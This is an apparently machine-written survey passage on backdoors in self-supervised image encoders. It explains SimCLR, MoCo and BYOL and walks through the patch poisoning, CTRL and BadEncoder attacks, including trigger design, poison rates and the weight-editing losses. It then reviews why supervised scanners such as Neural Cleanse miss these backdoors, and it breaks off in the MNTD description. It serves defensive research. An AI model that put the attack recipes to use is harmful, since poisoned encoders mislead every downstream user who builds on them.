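# Detecting and Removing Backdoors in Self-Supervised Image Encoders

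## Self-supervised image encoders and what a backdoor in one means

A self-supervised image encoder is a neural network that learns from unlabelled pictures to turn a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers called the picture's embedding. Pictures of similar things get similar embeddings, so someone who wants to tell road signs apart can run some labelled photographs through an existing encoder and train a small classifier on the embeddings, instead of training a large network from scratch. This small classifier is called a downstream classifier, and many downstream classifiers can use the same encoder.

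Most people who use an encoder did not train it. Pretraining, the long first stage on unlabelled pictures, takes more computing power than they have, so they download an encoder from a third party. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *BackdoorIDS* that these users often cannot be sure where the encoder came from. This gives an attacker a reason to plant a backdoor. An encoder with a backdoor produces ordinary embeddings for ordinary pictures, but when a picture carries a certain visual pattern, the trigger, the encoder gives it an embedding close to those of a class the attacker has chosen, the target class. In an example from *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), the downstream classifier labels a clean photograph of a ship "ship", but labels the same photograph "truck" once somebody stamps the trigger on it. This can happen even if the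 classifier's own training data is clean, because the backdoor is in the encoder.

### Learning from two views of one picture

Without labels, training needs some other signal about which pictures belong together. SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, gets that signal by altering each picture at random, twice. It crops out a random patch and resizes it, distorts the colours, and blurs the result. A batch of $N$ pictures becomes $2N$ altered pictures, or views. Two views of the same picture are a positive pair, and the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch serve as negatives. The encoder $f$ maps each view to its embedding $h$. A small extra network $g$, the projection head, then maps $h$ to a shorter vector $z$ of 128 numbers. Training adjusts both networks so as to lower the following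 loss for every positive pair $(i, j)$:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the projected vectors of the two views, and $z_k$ runs over all the views in the batch. The function $\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = u^\top v / (\|u\| \|v\|)$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ is 0 when $k = i$ and 1 otherwise, so the sum leaves out the comparison of view $i$ with itself. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant. Training sums the loss over all positive pairs, in both orders.

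The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for view $i$ out of $2N-1$ candidates. With $N = 4{,}096$ there are 8,191 candidates, and if all of them are equally similar to view $i$, the loss is $\ln 8191$, about 9.0. If the true partner instead has similarity 1 and every other view has similarity 0, the loss depends on the temperature. It only falls to about 7.0 at $\tau = 0.5$, the setting in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), but to about 0.005 at $\tau = 0.07$. The temperature therefore determines how hard training keeps pushing the negatives away after the positive pair has lined up.

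The choice of alterations affects what the encoder learns. Two crops of one picture mostly share the same colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a colour histogram was enough to tell pictures apart. If cropping is the only alteration, a network could match the views by colour and learn little about what is in them. Distorting the colours prevents this. In general, the encoder learns whatever survives the alterations and helps to match the views, whether or not a person would call it meaningful. This can include a pattern that an attacker has pasted into a picture, as well as a wheel or an ear.

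SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, so a large supply of them needs a large batch. MoCo, which He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, had proposed a few months earlier, avoids this by keeping a queue of vectors from recent batches. Each new batch goes in and the oldest drops out, and the length of the queue no longer depends on what fits in memory. The loss has the same form, with one positive and $K$ negatives from the queue. There is a catch, though. The stored vectors come from earlier states of the network, and if the network changes quickly they stop being comparable with the new ones. MoCo therefore computes them with a second copy of the encoder whose weights $\theta_k$ trail slowly behind the weights $\theta_q$ of the main one:

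$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q, \qquad m = 0.999$$

Gradient descent changes only $\theta_q$. He and colleagues got poor results when they instead copied the main encoder outright at every step. Much backdoor research uses a revised version, MoCo v2. According to *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), MoCo v2 mainly replaces the single-layer projection with a small multi-layer network, and also adds further alterations and a different learning-rate schedule.

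BYOL has no negatives at all. In this method, from Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, an online network processes one view and a target network, again a slow-moving average of the online one, processes the other. The online network has an additional part, the predictor $q$, which tries to guess the target network's output $z'$ from its own output $z$. The loss is the squared distance between the two after scaling both to length 1:

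$$\mathcal{L} = 2 - 2\,\frac{\langle q(z), z' \rangle}{\|q(z)\|\,\|z'\|}$$

A network that gave the same vector for every picture would bring this loss to zero and be useless. SimCLR and MoCo use negatives to prevent this failure, called collapse. Grill and colleagues did not see BYOL collapse. They hypothesise that the predictor and the slow average together keep the online network taking in more information. They also note that the target network's update does not follow the gradient of the loss, so there is no prior reason to expect the pair to settle at the loss's minimum. One of their experiments showed that a network can learn useful features by predicting the outputs of an untrained one. A randomly initialised network supported only 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, but a second network trained to predict its outputs reached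 18.8%. BYOL repeats that kind of step with a target that keeps improving, and reaches 74.3% with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL all train an encoder to produce similar embeddings for two views of the same picture, and keep only the encoder when training ends. Although this training uses no labels, Feng and colleagues observe that embeddings of pictures with the same label tend to cluster. A downstream classifier depends on those clusters, and so does a backdoor, since the attacker needs a region of the embedding space that later classifiers will assign to the target class.

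### Measuring the encoder and the backdoor

Researchers usually test an encoder with a linear probe, a downstream classifier with a single linear layer that is trained on labelled embeddings while the encoder stays fixed. The largest SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching a supervised ResNet-50. Backdoor researchers also use the probe as a stand-in for the victim's classifier.

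Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the probe's accuracy on pictures without a trigger. The attacker wants it to match that of an encoder without a backdoor, since a drop would reveal the attack. Attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures from other classes that the probe assigns to the target class. The trigger may be a patch trigger, confined to a small area, or a spread trigger, a faint change over the whole picture, for example at certain spatial frequencies.

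*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) provides an example of how the success rate is calculated. It used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, about 127,000 training pictures and 5,000 validation pictures (50 per class). Only pictures from the other 99 classes can be wrongly assigned to the target class, so at most $99 \times 50 = 4{,}950$ such errors are possible. The trigger was a 50-by-50-pixel square covering about 5% of the picture. With an encoder trained on poisoned data (a vision transformer, pretrained with a later version of MoCo), the probe wrongly assigned 1,709 triggered pictures to the target class, on average over ten choices of target and five runs. The success rate was therefore $1{,}709 / 4{,}950 = 34.5\%$.

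| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Wrongly assigned to target, with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70.5% | 64.6% | 27.2 | 0.5% |
| Backdoored | 70.6% | 46.9% | 1,708.9 | 34.5% |

The attack can't be detected from clean accuracy. The patch causes some errors with the clean encoder too, presumably because it covers part of the image, but fewer than 2% of those errors fall in the target class, compared with about 64% for the backdoored encoder. The attack's 34.5% success rate is well below the near-perfect rates reported elsewhere in this literature, but it still means that most of the errors fall in one class out of a hundred.

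Success rates from different papers are not always the same quantity. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, stamp the trigger on every test picture, including those that already belong to the target class, and count all that the classifier assigns there. In a dataset with ten equal classes, a flawless classifier on an honest encoder would then score 10%. They do report this baseline, and it can be large: 10.38% on the ten-class dataset STL-10, but 37.53% on the house-number dataset SVHN, where the target happened to be the most common digit. Their attack raised the two figures to 99.73% and 99.14%, so nothing hangs on the difference in that case. For a weaker attack it would. (Jia and colleagues also reserve "clean accuracy" for classifiers on honest encoders and say "backdoored accuracy" for the others, though the measurement is the same.)

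A success rate also measures the encoder and classifier together. When Tejankar and colleagues retrained the whole network on the labelled data instead of fitting a linear layer, the 1,709 errors fell to 686, or 13.9%. Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it, even though no one had tried to detect it.

### Two ways to plant a backdoor

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers only with the pretraining images. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who posts doctored images on public websites, where a script collecting training data may pick them up. The attacker doesn't control the training or need to know the architecture or settings. In their main experiment, about 650 images carried the trigger, which was half of one class and 0.5% of the whole dataset. Checking images by hand is hardly practical, because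 they note that it takes about as much work as labelling them, and some encoders are trained on a billion images.

An attacker who poisons the training data does not choose the training method, which can affect how often the attack succeeds. With the same architecture and 0.5% poisoning rate, Tejankar and colleagues measured attack success rates of 14.2% with MoCo v2 and 42.0% with BYOL.

Weight tampering removes that uncertainty, because the attacker controls the training process or edits a finished encoder, and can keep adjusting it until the backdoor works. Jia and colleagues describe two such attackers, a dishonest provider and a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it, for example on GitHub. They assume that the attacker has a collection of unlabelled pictures and at least one picture of the target class, but cannot interfere with the downstream classifier's data or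 training. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "data poisoning" and "training manipulation", and also allows an attacker who manipulates training to choose the architecture.

The distinction matters for defense because the two attacks leave different evidence. Poisoning leaves doctored pictures in a dataset, where someone might find them. Tampering alters the weights and may leave none in the published pretraining set. An honest provider who scraped poisoned pictures will unknowingly publish a backdoored encoder, and the person downloading it cannot tell whether the backdoor came from poisoning or tampering.

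### Three defenders and what each one holds

The party that pretrains the encoder holds the images. Tejankar and colleagues assume that this party is the defender, with an unlabelled dataset that may contain poisoned images, no knowledge of the trigger or the target class, and no separate set of images known to be clean. The defender must decide which images to discard before training again on the rest. Discarding clean images by mistake does fairly little harm here. When Tejankar and colleagues lost about 5% of a clean dataset this way, accuracy fell only slightly.

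After training, an auditor has the weights of the finished encoder and a few unlabelled pictures, and must determine whether the encoder contains a backdoor. Feng and colleagues allow their auditor little or no access to the pretraining data, reasoning that anyone with the whole dataset could train a new encoder instead of scanning the old one. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar assumption, using pictures that need not come from the pretraining set, but also aims to identify the likely target class and disable the backdoor without spoiling the encoder for normal use.

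The user at inference time has an encoder in service and one picture to put through it, and needs to know whether that picture carries a trigger. Papers differ on what else this user may have. Huang and colleagues allow only the picture and the encoder. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) adds a set of public unlabelled pictures and treats the defense as an alarm that goes off when a backdoor activates. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds other encoders that the user trusts and can run on the same picture, and *DEFUSE* (Chen and colleagues) adds a public image generator as well. All of these are now easy to download, but a public reference encoder is itself a downloaded encoder, and the user has to assume it is clean.

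A method made for one of these defenders does not solve another's problem. A filter that finds nearly every poisoned picture in a dataset cannot detect a backdoor that somebody added later by editing the weights. An auditor can correctly conclude that an encoder is backdoored without being able to tell which inputs carry the trigger, and flagging those inputs does not remove the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues therefore call tools that search a training set for poisoned samples "orthogonal" to their own. The methods' scores are not directly comparable either, because they count different things. A detection rate of 90% may refer to poisoned pictures in a training set, to encoders (444 of them in the tests by Feng and colleagues), or to single inputs during use.

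## How a backdoor enters an encoder and reaches downstream classifiers

In supervised training, an attacker can plant a backdoor by stamping a trigger on some pictures and labelling them all "truck". Self-supervised training has no labels to falsify, so the attacker has to manipulate the embeddings. Much of the research on defenses uses three early attacks as test cases. Two poison the pretraining data, and one rewrites the weights of a finished encoder.

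### A patch that only appears with the target class

Saha and colleagues put the trigger, a small square of random colours, at a random position in some of the pretraining pictures that already belong to the target class. If the target is "Rottweiler", only pictures of Rottweilers have the square.

During training, the two views of such a picture may show different parts of the dog in different colours, while the square looks nearly the same in both. Detecting the square is therefore an easy way to match the views, and the encoder becomes very good at it. Because the square only appears alongside Rottweilers, the encoder also learns it as another sign of a Rottweiler. If somebody later pastes the square on a picture of a boat, it can outweigh everything else in the picture.

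This explanation is a hypothesis, which Saha and colleagues tested, finding that the attack needs the square in both views. One view might have been enough, because random cropping sometimes leaves the square in only one view, and training then pulls that view toward one of a plain Rottweiler. To test this, they changed MoCo v2 so that one view came from the poisoned picture and the other from the clean original. The probe then wrongly assigned 52 triggered test pictures to the target class, down from 461. For an encoder without a backdoor, the number was 23.

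The attack also depends on adding the square to pictures of only one class. Poisoning 5% of the training pictures, chosen at random from all classes, lowered accuracy on triggered pictures by about five points. The targeted attack lowered accuracy nearly as much with a tenth as many poisoned pictures, and it made the classifier mislabel triggered pictures as the class the attacker chose.

The table gives the main results for ten targets, with 0.5% of ImageNet-100 poisoned. The success rates are again based on the number of images misclassified as the target, out of a possible 4,950.

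| Training method | Clean accuracy, honest encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Errors toward target, with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 60.0% | 61.6% | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 59.0% | 60.1% | 830 | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 19.2% | 20.2% | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 20.3% | 63 | 1.3% |

MSF is a relative of BYOL that also pulls each picture toward its nearest neighbours. Results varied widely around the averages. With BYOL, the backdoor caused 289 errors (6%) when the target was "vacuum cleaner" and 3,682 (74%) when it was "gas mask". Each target had its own trigger, so it is hard to know whether the target or the trigger caused the difference.

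Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods that do not pull two views together. Jigsaw trains a network to put the shuffled pieces of a picture in order, and RotNet trains it to predict how far a picture has been rotated. Saha and colleagues take the two methods' resistance to backdoors as support for the hypothesis. But both methods produce very poor encoders, which may be why they are hard to backdoor.

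Tejankar and colleagues provide some evidence for this from a poisoned BYOL encoder. After 20 epochs (passes through the data), its clean accuracy was 27.2% and the trigger caused only 73 pictures to be misclassified as the target, "Rottweiler", about as many as with Jigsaw or RotNet. After 60 epochs, its accuracy was 53.1% and the trigger caused 3,145 such errors. MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture, is a better test. It reached about 64% accuracy, and the attack raised its errors from 13 to only 82. But Saha and colleagues retrained the whole network on labelled pictures because MAE works badly with a linear probe, and this retraining also weakens backdoors.

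The attack's success depends heavily on the poison rate. With MoCo v2, doubling the rate to 1% raised the errors from 461 to 1,683, while at 0.05%, or roughly 65 pictures, the attack had almost no effect. Each class has about 1,300 pictures, so at 1% every picture of the target class carries the trigger. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more poisoned pictures from that of having no clean ones in the target class.

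### A colour pattern that survives cropping

Random crops often remove all or part of the patch, wasting many of the poisoned pictures. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* by fixing the patch in the lower right corner. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the attack's success rate with SimCLR fell from 33.2% to 10.5%, which is about chance.

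Their own attack, CTRL, uses a trigger spread across the whole picture. It strengthens certain spatial frequencies in the colour channels and leaves the brightness alone, which produces a faint, regular ripple of colour. People notice changes in colour less than changes in brightness, and any crop of the picture contains some of the ripple. As in the patch attack, only pictures of the target class carry the trigger during pretraining.

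Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model. Suppose the embedding of a triggered picture $x_*$ is a mixture of the embedding of the clean picture $x$ and that of the trigger $r$:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. Real encoders only behave like this approximately. Training raises the similarity between two views of the triggered picture. If $u$ stands for $f(x)$, $v$ for $f(r)$, and a prime marks the second view, that similarity is

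$$(1-\alpha)^2\,(u \cdot u') + \alpha^2\,(v \cdot v') + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(u \cdot v' + v \cdot u')$$

The first term measures the match between the two clean views, and the second measures the match between the two copies of the trigger. The last term helps the attacker, because raising it brings the trigger closer to pictures of the target class. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the three terms have weights of 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16.

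The same algebra suggests why the patch attack failed with the trigger in only one view. The similarity is then $(1-\alpha)\,(u \cdot u') + \alpha\,(v \cdot u')$. Two views of a dog usually match each other better than a coloured square matches a dog, so the encoder can raise this sum most easily by lowering $\alpha$, which means ignoring the trigger. With the trigger in both views, the two copies are nearly identical, so the encoder can raise the similarity more by representing the trigger strongly.

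A stronger trigger does not always help. Li and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how a trained encoder spreads out its embeddings, that the expected similarity between a triggered picture from another class and a clean picture of the target class is at least

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small non-negative number. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 0.14 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.55 at $\alpha = 0.78$, but falls below zero at $\alpha = 0.95$. An overwhelming trigger drowns out the target-class features in the poisoned pictures, so there is little left to link it to. Their measurements followed the same curve. As they strengthened the trigger in both the poisoned and the test pictures, the share of target-class pictures among a triggered picture's 100 nearest neighbours rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The success rate rose and fell in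 the same way, a little later.

The comparison of CTRL with the patch attack used a poison rate of 1%. The ranges below cover SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, a simpler variant of BYOL without the slow-moving average.

| Pretraining data | Success rate, patch | Success rate, CTRL | Clean accuracy, CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2–53.1% | 61.9–85.3% | 80.5–82.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2–6.3% | 42.3–83.9% | 47.6–52.6% |
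| ImageNet-100, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 5.5–10.2% | 20.4–39.2% | 40.2–45.9% |

The paper's headline success rate of at least 99% comes from a separate test, in which Li and colleagues kept the trigger faint in the poisoned pictures but made it up to five times as strong in the test pictures. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, this raised the success rate from 36% to 99%. An attacker can do this because the test picture doesn't have to go unnoticed in a training set, but a stronger trigger is also easier to notice.

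### Rewriting a finished encoder

BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, has no poison rate, because it leaves the pretraining data alone. It starts from a clean encoder $f$ and trains a copy of it, $f'$, to add the backdoor. The attacker needs a collection $D$ of unlabelled pictures, a trigger $e$, and a reference picture $r$ of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck. For a single target, the training lowers the sum of three losses:

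$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $x \oplus e$ is picture $x$ with the trigger on it, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 1 by default. $L_0$ moves the embedding of every triggered picture toward that of the reference picture. $L_1$ keeps the reference picture's embedding where the clean encoder put it, so that a classifier still classifies the picture as a truck. $L_2$ does the same for the embeddings of ordinary pictures, which preserves clean accuracy.

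Jia and colleagues removed each loss in turn, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a downstream classifier for STL-10. A classifier built on the original clean encoder had an accuracy of 76.14%.

| Loss removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| $L_0$ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| $L_1$ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| $L_2$ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

The last row is a little surprising, since $L_2$ is meant to protect clean accuracy. Without it, the classifier becomes so inaccurate that it no longer classifies the reference picture as a truck, even though the encoder may still map the triggered pictures close to that picture.

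With all three losses, the success rate was between 95.0% and 99.7% for six combinations of pretraining and downstream data. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original, but on the house-number dataset SVHN it rose from 58.5% to about 69%, perhaps because the extra training improved the features for noisy pictures of digits. The attacker does not need the original pretraining data. With 10,000 pictures of food as the collection $D$, the success rate was 98.2% on STL-10, 93.3% on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB and 84.8% on SVHN.

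### How the poisoning attacks fared in other hands

Most of these success rates come from the people who designed the attacks. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead re-ran six data-poisoning attacks to find out whether the owner of a dataset could plant a trigger in it and later prove that somebody had trained an encoder on it. They used the same architecture (ResNet-18) throughout and four training methods: SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. On CIFAR-10, the target was "truck" and the poison rate was 1%.

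| Attack | Success rate, CIFAR-10 | Success rate, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch attack | 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) | Near chance |
| CTRL | 97.9% (SimCLR), 93.2% (SimSiam), about 66% (BYOL), chance (MoCo v2) | Near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | Chance | Not run |
| CorruptEncoder | Chance | Not run |
| BLTO | 90.8–92.8% | About 10 points lower, and unstable |
| Noisy Alignment | Above 88%, nearly 100% with SimCLR and BYOL | Nearly 100%, but about 85% with MoCo v2 |

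Chance is about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100. None of the attacks reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 much; it stayed between 75% and 85%. The two attacks that worked everywhere, BLTO and Noisy Alignment, are more recent. BLTO optimises its trigger against simulated training, and Noisy Alignment lays out each poisoned image so that random crops pair the trigger with the target class.

Some of the failures reflect the experimental set-up more than the attack. Dai and colleagues kept the patch the same size in pixels when they moved to ImageNet-100, where the pictures are seven times as wide and as high as in CIFAR-10. A patch that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture would cover only 0.1% of an ImageNet-100 picture. Saha and colleagues used a patch that covered about 5% of the larger pictures, so the near-chance result does not contradict theirs. PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder assume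 that the target class is missing from the rest of the pretraining data, but CIFAR-10 contains thousands of clean pictures of trucks. Dai and colleagues think that these pictures prevented the encoder from forming a stable link between truck and trigger.

Other disagreements are harder to explain. In the re-run, CTRL failed completely with MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, but Zheng and colleagues measured a 77.5% success rate with the same training method and dataset. On ImageNet-100 with BYOL, they measured 45.1% and Li and colleagues measured 37.9%, but the re-run's success rate was almost zero. Differences in picture size, trigger strength or training time could be responsible. A success rate for CTRL is therefore only meaningful alongside its set-up, and testing a defense in a set-up where CTRL barely works gives little evidence that the defense is effective.

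### Which downstream classifiers inherit the backdoor

A downstream classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer only if the victim reuses the encoder without changing it too much, the encoder maps triggered pictures close to the target class, and the classifier has a label for that class or something like it. Even so, papers on these attacks often describe inheritance as automatic. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, write that any downstream classifier fine-tuned on a backdoored encoder inherits the backdoor.

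Ordinary retraining does not reliably break the first condition. When Li and colleagues retrained the whole network on labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, the success rate of the CTRL attack fell from 86.3% to 71.7%. With a fainter trigger, it fell only from 67.3% to 65.1%. The second condition can hold almost perfectly. Feng and colleagues put a trigger on 1,024 random CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the average cosine similarity between their embeddings was 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, compared with 0.29 in a clean one. A classifier that uses the backdoored encoder can therefore hardly distinguish these pictures, whatever its labels are.

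A downstream classifier's labels determine what answer it gives when the trigger is present. Feng and colleagues backdoored an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, with a picture of the digit one from SVHN as the target, and built three classifiers on it. The attack success rate on SVHN was 100%. Their table has a dash instead of a number for STL-10, which consists of animals and vehicles, and for GTSRB. Neither dataset has a class for the digit one, so no image can be misclassified as that digit. The trigger may still harm these classifiers in ways the success rate cannot measure.

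Zheng and colleagues poisoned an encoder's CIFAR-10 pretraining data and report attack success rates of 48.3% on CIFAR-10, 36.6% on STL-10 and 38.3% on GTSRB. They use the usual definition of success, in which a triggered image is misclassified as the target class. Their example target, "airplane", is also a class in STL-10. But GTSRB's 43 classes are all traffic signs, and CIFAR-10 has no traffic sign class, so no CIFAR-10 target would fit the definition on GTSRB. They do not name the sign they counted. It may have been the one that triggered images were most often classified as, or one that happened to share the target's label number. If they counted a single sign, 38.3% is far above chance and shows that triggered images tend to get the same label in the new task, but not that the attacker could choose which label.

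When a downstream classifier lacks the backdoor's target class, its errors tend to fall on similar classes. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor for "truck" and found that a classifier without that class often answered "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". Something similar happens even when the classifier has the target class. Saha and colleagues poisoned all the Rottweilers in the full 1,000-class ImageNet, 0.1% of the data, and the five most common wrong answers for triggered pictures were all dog breeds, including Rottweiler. With fine-grained labels, counting only errors toward the exact target can therefore miss much of the damage.

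For tasks with different labels, Li and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy instead. After pretraining on poisoned CIFAR-100 pictures with SimCLR, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 55.7% of clean pictures and 20.5% of triggered ones. This measure doesn't require naming a target, but some of the loss may come from the trigger degrading the picture. Separating that effect from the backdoor's requires a comparison with an encoder without a backdoor.

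Dai and colleagues used a third measure, the average similarity between a classifier's outputs for triggered pictures minus the same average for clean ones. They pretrained encoders on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and then trained classifiers for other datasets. For CTRL with SimCLR, the difference computed from predicted class probabilities was 0.31 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.10 on STL-10. For the patch attack with SimCLR, it rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10. With BYOL, the patch attack's difference computed from the final labels alone fell from 0.04 to −0.11. The triggered pictures' labels were therefore less alike than the clean pictures' labels, though the probabilities still showed a trace of the trigger.

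An attacker who can guess the downstream task can aim for a particular class in it. In BadEncoder, the attacker picks a task and a class and finds a matching reference picture. Tejankar and colleagues showed that data poisoning can also target a chosen class. They put the trigger on all 700 training pictures of one dish from Food101, a dataset of food pictures, and added these to the ImageNet-100 pretraining data. They then trained an encoder on this data with BYOL, and a linear probe on the encoder's output to recognise the 101 foods.

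| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Errors toward target, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 47.6% | 39.4% | 28 |
| Backdoored | 47.9% | 12.4% | 3,127 |

These are averages over four dishes. The test set has 5,050 pictures, 50 of which show the target dish, so the average success rate was about 63%, ranging from 43% for panna cotta to 86% for deviled eggs. The average is higher than the 42.0% measured for BYOL at nearly the same poison rate when the target was an ImageNet-100 class. One possible reason is that every picture of the target dish in the pretraining data carried the trigger, whereas half of the pictures in the ImageNet-100 class were clean. The probe's training set also included the attacker's 700 original pictures, presumably without the trigger, which may have helped the attack. The 700 pictures made up about 0.5% of the pretraining data. The attacker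 needed no access to the classifier but had to guess that somebody would use the encoder to recognise food.

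## Why defenses made for labelled training fall short

Someone who has downloaded an encoder could try to check it for backdoors by training a downstream classifier on it and scanning that classifier with a tool made for supervised models. Two groups have tried this, each with the scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS.

### Scanning a downstream classifier

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut, because a small change is enough to move any picture into the target class. Their scanner takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest trigger that makes the classifier give that label to clean pictures from other classes. The trigger has a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For a label $y_t$, the search minimises

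$$\ell\big(y_t,\, h(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $A(x, m, \Delta)$ is picture $x$ with the trigger on it, and $\ell$ is the classification error. The last term penalises the size of the trigger, and the search adjusts that term's weight $\lambda$ so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the pictures.

This gives one trigger per label. Each trigger's anomaly index is the distance between its size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. The scanner flags a label if its trigger is smaller than the median and has an index above 2. For example, if the median size is 100 pixels and the median distance is 15, a trigger of 40 pixels has an index of $60 / (1.4826 \times 15) = 2.7$. In the original tests, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2.

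*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from single neurons instead. It varies the activation of one neuron while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and picks out neurons that strongly raise one label's score for any picture. Because an ordinary feature can sometimes do this too, ABS then searches for a trigger that activates the neuron, and measures the share of clean pictures it moves to that label. The share was 100% for most backdoored networks, but reached 80% for a few clean ones. Some of the triggers recovered from clean CIFAR-10 networks looked like antlers and turned other pictures into "deer". The tests on encoders used a threshold of 88%.

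Feng and colleagues scanned the three classifiers described earlier, which share a CIFAR-10 encoder backdoored to target the digit one from SVHN. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on encoders backdoored with the patch attack and with CTRL, using "airplane" as the target.

| Backdoor in the encoder | Classifier's dataset | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
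| Target "one" from SVHN | SVHN | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| | STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| Patch attack, target "airplane" | CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| | GTSRB | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| CTRL, target "airplane" | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | 1.16 | 0.37 |

Both scanners found a backdoor in only two of the nine classifiers, and the patch attack on CIFAR-10 only just crossed both thresholds. Neither table includes a classifier built on a clean encoder, so a score of 2.05 or 0.89 is hard to interpret.

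Feng and colleagues conclude that the auditor must know which task the attacker targeted and have labelled data for it. That data may be private, and an encoder can serve many tasks. Some uses involve no trained classifier to scan. Image-text models such as CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of candidate captions.

A missing target class can't be the whole explanation, because both scanners missed the patch attack on STL-10, which does contain airplanes. The backdoor may have been too weak in that classifier. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues measured a 36.6% success rate on STL-10, far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires, so the attacker's own patch would not qualify.

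The misses in the test by Feng and colleagues are more puzzling. Their backdoored encoder gave triggered pictures almost identical embeddings, so even a classifier of traffic signs should give nearly all of them the same label. A small trigger for that label should therefore exist, but perhaps the search didn't find it, or it didn't stand out because the triggers for other labels were small too.

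Neural Cleanse misses CTRL because it is designed to find small triggers, and CTRL's trigger covers the whole image. Liu and colleagues had already seen this weakness in supervised networks. In their tests on one CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse found every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%, and none with larger triggers.

### The cost of a meta-classifier

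Another approach is to learn from examples what backdoored networks look like. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced MNTD, which trains thousands of "shadow" networks on the same task as the suspect one. Half of them are clean and half have backdoors with random triggers and targets. MNTD then runs ten query inputs through every shadow network, joins each network's outputs into one vector, and trains a small meta-classifier on these vectors to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. During this training, it also adjusts the queries to bring out the differences. To test a suspect network, the defender only needs to run the ten queries through it.

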